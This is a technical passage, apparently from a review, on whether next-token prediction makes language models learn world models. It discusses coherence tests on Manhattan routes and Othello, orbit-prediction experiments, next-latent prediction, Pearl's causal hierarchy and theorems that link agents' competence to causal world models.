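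An ideal observer could identify the current direction 76 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing. A linear map from the small transformer's activations identified it 58 per cent of the time and matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. For a second network, trained on text in which the program could jump to any of the other seven directions, the figures on the same test documents were 52 per cent and 0.41. Most of what the map recovered therefore came from recognising each direction's effect on the words, which both networks had learned. Knowledge of how the hidden state changes accounts for at most the 0.08 difference in R². The two networks did equally well on text before the first change of direction, where that knowledge is useless, which supports this interpretation.

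With natural text, researchers don't know which beliefs to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a language model's activations.

According to this 2026 paper, such a shape can also appear when several features each cover a different part of a range of contexts and none of them encodes a probability. The prediction and intervention tests both supported interpreting the shape as a belief state in only one of the clusters the paper examined.

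## Why can near-perfect prediction go with an incoherent world model?

In a finite world with fixed rules, a model that always identifies exactly which tokens can legally come next has recovered the states and rules of that world, at least in its behaviour. Vafa and colleagues proved this in 2024, but they also found in experiments that some networks chose a legal token almost every time and still behaved inconsistently. The theorem doesn't cover those networks because it requires correct predictions after every legal sequence. A model can be right nearly always while getting most of the world's structure wrong.

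### Almost always legal

In the Connect Four variant with 1,000 rows, the program that gives all seven columns equal probability nearly always picks a legal move. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the program has no excess loss until a column is full, about 300 moves before the end of a 7,000-move game. Its excess loss over the whole game therefore averages about 0.023 nats per move. With columns a hundred times as high, the average would be about 0.0023, because full columns would affect a smaller share of the moves. So for any excess loss above zero, a predictor can do at least that well without tracking the board if the columns are high enough.

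Two different positions can allow many of the same long sequences of moves. In one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues describe, about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> sequences of 29 moves are legal from both, but a sequence of four moves is enough to tell them apart. A test of the next move alone can't distinguish these boards, because the same next moves are legal from both.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to design two tests that examine continuations longer than one token. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A model "allows" a token if it gives it a probability above some cutoff, which was 1 per cent in the main experiments. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after one but not the other. Among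 other things, it measures how many of these differences the model reproduces. The equal-probability program reproduces none of them.

### How small errors add up

The program's weakness is obvious when it generates a whole game from its own probabilities. The game is legal only if the program chooses every column exactly 1,000 times, which has a probability of about one in 94 billion.

An average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up, by the chain rule, to a divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The same loss can do different amounts of harm, depending on the kind of error. Suppose a model gives illegal tokens a total probability of 1 per cent at every step and is otherwise correct. Its excess loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, and it generates 1,000 legal tokens in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose instead that every step offers two equally likely synonyms,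 and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.57. Its excess loss is also about 0.01 nats per token, but everything it generates is legal.

### A street map made of turns

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths after randomly altering street lengths, and as random walks.

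All three networks chose a legal turn almost every time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of the new journeys it attempted. The other tests gave very different results:

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations allowed after two routes to the same state | Separating continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% |
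| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were more damaging than random ones.

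Detours harmed the two networks trained on shortest paths the most. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the shortest-path network, and from 96 to 52 per cent for the one trained on altered shortest paths. At 10 per cent, the shares fell to 8 and 3 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

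Not all of this counts against the shortest-path network as a predictor. An ideal predictor of shortest paths would give zero probability to most legal turns, so it would also miss most of the separating continuations. The training data also don't determine what it should do after a detour. But an ideal predictor would make the same predictions after two shortest routes that meet on the way to the same destination, and the network usually didn't. The low compression score is therefore the best evidence of incoherence, although the test can exaggerate a small difference if one probability is just above the cutoff and the other just below it.

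Random walks include turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take, and including those turns probably matters more than the amount of data. The altered shortest paths contained 14 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones, and the network trained on them was much larger, but it did no better on compression. Results were similar in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

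*World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply published in September 2026, found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network. It also showed, by intervening on the network, that the network uses this map to navigate. If the paper is right, the tangled map reconstructed from the network's routes reflects errors in producing routes, not in the stored map. This is a strong reply for the random-walk network because it rests on interventions as well as probes, but it doesn't remove the evidence against the two networks trained on shortest paths.

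### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained it on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers.

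In Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include distance. With a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

Part of this test requires information that the orbits barely contain. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its orbit hardly does if the star is much heavier. A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow almost the same path, though the heavy one makes the star wobble slightly more. The data recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is often too coarse to show the wobble. Even an ideal predictor of these sequences might not be able to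 infer the planet's mass. But this doesn't obviously explain why some of the formulas did not include distance.

The same study suggests that networks may instead learn which next moves are legal. After further training to output the board, Othello networks often produced wrong boards that still had the right set of legal moves. In tests on new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with perfect prediction, because a transformer's last layer needs only enough information to predict the next token.

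In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues replied that the format of the data and the length of the context had prevented the orbit network from learning Newton's model. They gave transformers continuous coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise to the contexts during training to make the networks less sensitive to their own errors. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse's dimensions fell to about 0.9.

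Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction here because every star in their data had the same mass. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}-\frac{GM}{|r_t|^3}\,r_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where *r* is the planet's position relative to the star and *GM* is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the star.

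In this experiment, the networks with longer contexts learned the geometric model and made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Only networks with a restricted context represented force accurately. The result undermines the claim that prediction alone leads to the deepest mechanism, but it doesn't support the claim that transformers learn only surface statistics, because an ellipse and a planet's place on it also compactly describe the system's state.

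### Where the gap comes from

Some contexts are too rare to affect the average loss much. A mistake raises the average by the extra loss it causes multiplied by its frequency. If a route requires a correction once in a million turns, and the network gives the right turn a probability of one in a thousand instead of near certainty, the average loss rises by only 0.000007 nats. The taxi detours are an example of such rare contexts, and tests on typical routes would also miss the mistakes made there. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore construct legal chess games designed to make a model predict an illegal move.

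Limited data can prevent a network from learning how its tokens are related. The orbit network had 7,000 possible tokens for each coordinate. Their vectors started out random, so before training, those for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86. In small experiments on waves, doubling the number of possible tokens required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Extra data helped less in larger experiments, so reducing the number of possible tokens was more effective.

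A network's architecture may also make the right rule hard to apply. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained networks to judge which actions are possible after a sequence of earlier ones. Whether someone can walk through a door, for example, depends on the most recent action that opened or closed it. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over earlier positions and may not favour the latest. Stick-breaking attention works backwards from the latest action, giving each action a share of the remaining weight based on its relevance. If three earlier actions each have a relevance score of 0.9, the latest gets a weight of 0.9, the one before it 0.09, and the earliest 0.009. Only the transformers with this kind of attention generalised to long sequences.

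Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, can also fail to find a solution that the architecture allows. Núñez-Molina and colleagues designed another network with one attention head for each fact about the world, such as whether the door is open. They proved that, with the right parameters, it can classify every sequence correctly. But it was harder to train than the more conventional network and needed larger datasets to generalise reliably.

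Both designs could still produce rules that standard planning programs used to reach new goals from new starting situations. This is good evidence that a system can acquire a usable model of both states and rules by learning which action can come next. But the training data included impossible sequences labelled as such, and ordinary text rarely provides such labels.

### Predicting the next state as well as the next token

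If a network can reach low next-token loss with an incoherent solution, one response is to change what it has to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Developers can discard the small network after training.

Their theorem assumes two things about the transformer's final-layer state *h<sub>t</sub>*:

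1. The exact probabilities of the next token can be read from *h<sub>t</sub>*.
2. An exact update rule gives *h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> from *h<sub>t</sub>* and the next token.

*h<sub>t</sub>* is therefore a sufficient statistic for the whole future. We can find the probability of any continuation by reading off the probability of its first token, updating the state as if that token had occurred, reading off the probability of the second, and so on. Ordinary training enforces only the first condition, since a transformer can recover information missing from *h<sub>t</sub>* by attending to earlier tokens.

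The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact state, because a state that stored the entire text would meet both conditions. In practice, the size of the state limits what it can hold. Teoh and colleagues report that training with the extra objective gives more compact representations than ordinary training, and better results on tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning. However, trained networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately.

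Another approach is to train the network to predict several future tokens at once. Exact next-token probabilities already determine the probabilities of later tokens, so this doesn't change the ideal predictor and can only change which imperfect networks training finds. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that multi-token prediction makes the network's internal states more similar for histories that lead to the same later token.

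Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also create false connections. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny linear model on two paths, A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Their remedy trains the predicted states to match both the states the network later reaches and the tokens that actually occur.

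On artificial street networks, the model's internal states for routes with the same goal and the same next position had an average similarity of 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens, and 0.38 with the remedy. A similarity of 1 means that the states point in exactly the same direction, so even the best model was far from having one representation for each situation.

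### When one correct step is not enough

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, object that a model that predicts the next internal state well may still predict poorly many steps ahead. In their first example, each step multiplies a number by 0.9 and adds a random shock. Their fitted model recovered the 0.9 almost exactly, but its average squared error rose from 0.998 after one step to 5.10 after sixteen. The error came almost entirely from the shocks, which even someone who knew the rule perfectly could not foresee.

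Two other examples are more damaging. In the first, each value is the square of the previous one plus a random shock with mean zero and variance one. Starting from 0, the best single prediction for the next step is 0, and applying the rule again gives 0 for the second step. But the correct average for the second step is 1, because squaring makes negative shocks positive. In the second example, a point moves around a circle, but the predictor receives only its horizontal position, which is the same on the way up as on the way down. The error after sixteen steps was 0.778 for a predictor given one position and 0.056 for one given the last eight.

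*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives two extreme constructions. A network whose internal state never changes can predict its next state perfectly, but it can predict tokens only from their overall frequencies. Another network can predict tokens perfectly while part of its state drifts at random, as long as that part doesn't affect its output.

These constructions don't refute Teoh and colleagues' theorem. A constant state fails the theorem's first condition whenever the context helps to predict the next token. The other examples use an update rule that doesn't receive the next token, while their method uses one that does. Once an ordinary transformer receives that token, its next state is fully determined, but the current state may still lack information needed to calculate that next state.

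Inexact updates remain a problem for any such method. Suppose each update adds an error of typical size *s*, and the rule can multiply the distance between two states by at most *L*. Hong shows that after *H* steps the error is at most

$$s\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq1).$$

If *L* is 0.9, the total error cannot exceed ten times *s*. If *L* is 1.1, an error of 0.001 at each step could add up to about 1.16 after fifty steps. This matters most for systems that repeatedly update an internal state without producing tokens. In ordinary text prediction, the network calculates its state from the actual text at each position, so errors in an update rule don't carry over from one prediction to the next.

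## When do goals and interventions make a world model necessary?

A record of what happened may not determine what would have happened if someone had intervened, so even an ideal predictor of the record may not capture this. An agent that has to achieve many different goals, or keep performing well when conditions change, usually must. Several theorems show that such an agent must have learned how its environment works, but they apply only partly to language models, because a pure predictor has no goals and takes no actions.

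### One log, two causal structures

Suppose a greenhouse log records each day whether the heater was on and whether the window was open. Both were true on 40 per cent of days and neither on another 40 per cent. On 10 per cent only the heater was on, and on the remaining 10 per cent only the window was open. Two simple explanations could account for this. In the first, the heater comes on at random on half of all days, and the gardener opens the window on 80 per cent of the heated days and 20 per cent of the others. In the second, the gardener opens the window at random on half of all days, and a thermostat turns on the heater on 80 per cent of the days with an open window and 20 per cent of the others.

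Both explanations give every possible log the same probability, so they are another case of several worlds behind one text. They differ if a visitor forces the window open:

| Probability that the heater is on | Heater affects window | Window affects heater |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows an open window | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A visitor forces the window open | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(window open). To calculate its effect, we write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

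$$P(\text{heater})\,P(\text{window}\mid\text{heater})\quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{window})\,P(\text{heater}\mid\text{window}).$$

We then drop the factor for the variable the visitor sets, since its usual causes no longer control it. The first product leaves P(heater), which is 0.5. The second leaves P(heater | window), which is 0.8 for an open window.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first concerns observations, such as how likely the heater is to be on when we see an open window. The second concerns interventions, such as what happens if we open the window ourselves. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the heater would have been on yesterday with the window shut, given that the window was open and the heater was on.

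*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that even complete knowledge of the first level of the causal hierarchy (statistical associations) is almost never enough to answer every question at the second (the effects of interventions).

Experiments can also leave questions at the third level open. Suppose the heater comes on 80 per cent of the time if we force the window open and 20 per cent if we force it shut. One thermostat might respond to the weather. On the coldest 20 per cent of days the heater comes on either way, and on another 60 per cent it comes on only if the window is open. If we forced the window open yesterday and the heater came on, the probability that it would have come on with the window shut is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Another thermostat might turn the heater on only if the window is open on 80 per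 cent of days, and only if it is shut on the rest, which makes that probability zero. An experiment that records only the window and the heater can't distinguish these thermostats, because the window can't be both open and shut on the same day.

### When the text reports experiments

People also write about what happened when they intervened. If a report describes a hundred days on which visitors forced the window open, and then lists the heater's state on each, the ideal predictor must give different probabilities under the two explanations. A predictor that used 0.5 when the true probability was 0.8 would have an excess loss of 0.193 nats per day, or about 19 nats over the report.

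The text may not need to describe a full experiment. Richens and Everitt point out that data from changed conditions can in principle reveal the direction of causation, even if the data cover only one of the two variables. In the greenhouse example, heater readings from a month when someone had jammed the window open would be enough.

So an ideal predictor of human writing has to get the effects of many interventions right, but only interventions that writers might report, and it could store their results one by one. A near-ideal predictor can get these effects wrong with little increase in its average loss, because such reports are rare. Counterfactual sentences provide even less evidence about the effects of interventions, since "I would have caught the train if I had left earlier" mainly shows what the writer believes.

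### The good regulator theorem

The claim that success requires a model is much older than language models. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

The theorem is weaker than its title. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. The usual interpretation treats this assignment of actions to states as the model, but the regulator could assign the same action to every state. For example, if shut vents keep a greenhouse at a constant temperature in all weather, a regulator that always keeps them shut minimises entropy without containing any information about the weather.

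### Coping with changed conditions

A fixed response is much less likely to work if conditions change in many ways. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise utility. The decision doesn't affect the environment, as when the agent classifies a picture or predicts a number. Somebody then changes the environment by fixing a variable's value, shifting it or reversing it, or by choosing among such changes at random. The agent knows what has changed but gets no further training.

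Suppose the agent still makes the best decision after every such change. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks in which the environment's probabilities affect the best decision, the agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that influences its payoff, including which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. If the agent has some regret, meaning that it falls short of the best achievable payoff, its decisions determine an approximate model. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to choose well after any of these changes.

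The proof finds the point where the agent's decision switches. Suppose the agent in the greenhouse bets on whether the heater is on, without looking. With probability *q* a visitor forces the window open, and otherwise turns the heater off. If the window affects the heater, the heater is on with probability 0.8*q*, so the best bet switches from "off" to "on" when *q* passes 0.625. If the window has no effect on the heater, the probability is 0.5*q*, and "on" is never the better bet. The agent's choices reveal the direction of causation, even though the agent never states a probability.

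"Almost all" excludes coincidences, such as a variable that affects only the spread of an outcome when the best decision depends only on the average. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data and any built-in assumptions don't determine the causal direction, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after all these changes.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

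Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and each can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

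Let *p* be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices determine an estimate *p̂* with

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

| True probability | Failure rate | Depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
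| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 |

An agent that meets the condition for long enough goals must encode accurate probabilities, even if its failure rate is high. Rare transitions are an exception. In the last row, the possible error is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the transition can happen.

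The proof uses either-or goals:

1. Pick a state, an action and a possible result, and count that result as a success.
2. Offer the agent two ways to achieve its goal. If its first move is "left", it must go on to try the action 50 times and get at most *k* successes. If its first move is "right", it must get more than *k*.
3. Record the agent's first move for each value of *k*, starting from zero.
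4. Find the value at which the agent switches from "right" to "left", and divide it by 50.

When *p* is 0.5, the chance of at most 25 successes is 0.556, and the chance of more than 25 is 0.444. The second is 80 per cent of the first, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose "left". At *k* = 24 the two chances are swapped, so the agent must choose "right". The switch therefore comes at 25, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5. The general bound is looser because it has to hold in every case.

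Fifty trials with two subgoals each, plus the first move, give a goal depth of 101. The agent needs to be reliable only on the goals that the proof uses, not on every goal of that depth.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. In tests with a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents gained experience, even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But the researchers had built an explicit model into these agents, which used it to plan. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model, not whether an agent would develop one on its own.

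### Agents with only immediate goals

In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must be met immediately after its first action, its choices give no information about the value of any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

For example, an agent whose goal is to light a lamp may have to choose between two buttons. Pressing the first is optimal whether the buttons work 60 and 40 per cent of the time or 99 and 1 per cent. The proof uses the case where both buttons are equally likely to work, because either choice is then optimal and the shared probability could be anything from zero to one.

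This result may not apply to next-token predictors, even though their task also covers only one step. The agent in the theorem reveals only which action it prefers, while a predictor gives numerical probabilities. If a text recorded which button somebody pressed and whether the lamp lit, the ideal predictor would have to give each button's true success rate, as long as nothing else affected both the choice and the result.

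### Bets on a partly hidden world

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends these results to agents that sometimes act at random and need to do well only on average. The proofs turn prediction into bets on yes-or-no events. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and an agent bets on it 80 per cent of the time and against it 20 per cent of the time. It wins with probability 0.68, which is 15 per cent below the best possible 0.8. In general, if the event's probability is a distance *m* from one half and the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, then

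$$\text{regret}=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m},$$

where regret is the proportional shortfall. For *m* = 0.3 the fraction is 0.75, so an average regret of 0.03 on such bets means that the agent makes the worse bet 4 per cent of the time.

This also gives a result about memory when the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, so its average regret is 0.375 however it bets. Low regret therefore requires the agent's memory to distinguish predictive states, but only where the bets test the difference by a clear margin.

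Even-odds bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. If the agent always chooses correctly, ten evenly spaced lotteries determine the event's probability to within 0.05.

When the agent sees the whole state and its actions amount to interventions, its bets reveal approximately what each action would do. Nayebi proves that the bets don't generally reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent is optimal. The two thermostats show why, because they respond to each window position with the same probabilities but differ in how their responses to different positions are related.

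*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work out which environment it is in. Suppose two cities have identical-looking junctions, but the left road is closed in one and the right road in the other. A driver who does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. If the driver's overall shortfall is at most a tenth of the expected loss from a wrong turn at the junction, the distributions of memory states in the two cities must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Memory can distinguish the cities without containing a map of them, and Yamin and colleagues can recover the effects of actions from memory only by also assuming that it can predict how well each action would serve certain additional goals.

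*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) shows that an agent loses nothing by failing to tell two states apart if the same action is best in both. The paper also considers a choice between two actions when the goal is to finish near a target on a plane and the penalty is the squared distance from it. Three numbers determine the better action for any target. Two are the coordinates of the difference between the actions' average finishing positions, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed point. The agent can choose correctly without reconstructing the hidden state, but it still needs these predictions about what its actions will do.

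### What carries over to a language model

A pure text predictor doesn't meet the main conditions of these theorems. Its training minimises average loss on one distribution of text, and nothing requires it to achieve every goal of a given depth or to cope with every change in the world. Text also shows only part of the world's state. Nayebi's theorem on memory comes closest to applying, because it covers average performance and partial observation. Since text prediction involves no actions, the theorem becomes an approximate version of the argument that a perfect predictor must separate causal states.

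A model that predicts text about actions well can still be wrong about their effects. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and the case notes never mention severity. A drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 60 per cent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. In the notes, 63 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 76 per cent of untreated patients, and an ideal predictor of the notes gives the same figures. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 75 per cent would recover, and if they gave it to nobody, 60 per cent would. Someone who used the predictor to choose a treatment would therefore withhold the drug, even though it helps both severe and mild cases.

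Developers also train language models to carry out tasks, and a model that succeeds at enough varied, long tasks is closer to the agents in the theorems. But it could have learned what actions do from this later training, so its success would not show that prediction alone had produced a world model.

### Encoded in the policy or represented inside?

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the example with 50 trials, the procedure gives the agent up to 50 goals, records one choice for each and calculates a probability from the point where the choices switch. "Encoded" is a weak condition, because a table that listed the right first move for every goal would also count as encoding a model. So the theorem doesn't show that a simple function can read a state from the activations, as Li, Viégas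 and Wattenberg require.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all the goals taken together, but the activations for a single goal need only contain enough information to choose the next action.

Nayebi's theorem concerns internal memory, but a transformer can satisfy it without computing a state, because its context already distinguishes any two histories. Nayebi also proves that if two agents with almost no regret remember only what the bets require, their memories must be the same except for relabelling. The relabelling can be arbitrarily complicated, so this result doesn't guarantee a simple readout.

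### Effects as evidence about their causes

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) trains transformers to predict text generated from a known causal structure. A program calculates each of 64 variables from its direct causes, then flips the sign of the result with probability 0.25. The text lists some of the variables and their values. The paper tests whether a network can predict the value calculated from a variable's causes, before any random flip.

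Suppose the causes imply a value of +1, and one effect copies the variable's actual value but has its own 25 per cent chance of a flip. A predictor that uses only the causes should predict the average value, 0.5. One that also sees the effect should predict 0.8 if the effect is +1 and 0 if it is −1. The average squared errors are:

| Information used | Error on the actual value | Error on the value before the flip |
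|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Causes and effect | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Arpit proves that this happens whenever effects can come before the variable in the text. Using these effects lowers the training loss, which depends on the actual values, but raises the error in the test. A larger network doesn't fix this, because the proof compares the best possible predictors.

This doesn't show that the better predictor lacks a causal model. A reader who knows exactly how rain wets streets should still infer rain from a wet street. The training loss rewards working out what actually happened, while Arpit's test scores predictions of what the causes alone would produce. The difference would matter if somebody had set the effect by hand, because the effect would then no longer be evidence about its usual causes.

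Networks trained on text that put causes before effects still made much larger errors when test texts put many effects first. These experiments used networks of up to 85 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

Arpit's remedy adds copies of the training texts in which a variable's effects appear before it, and trains the network to make the same prediction for the variable as it does without those effects. This led to lower errors than ordinary training, most clearly when many effects came first. But making the copies requires knowing which variables are effects, so this causal information comes from whoever prepares the data, not from next-token prediction.
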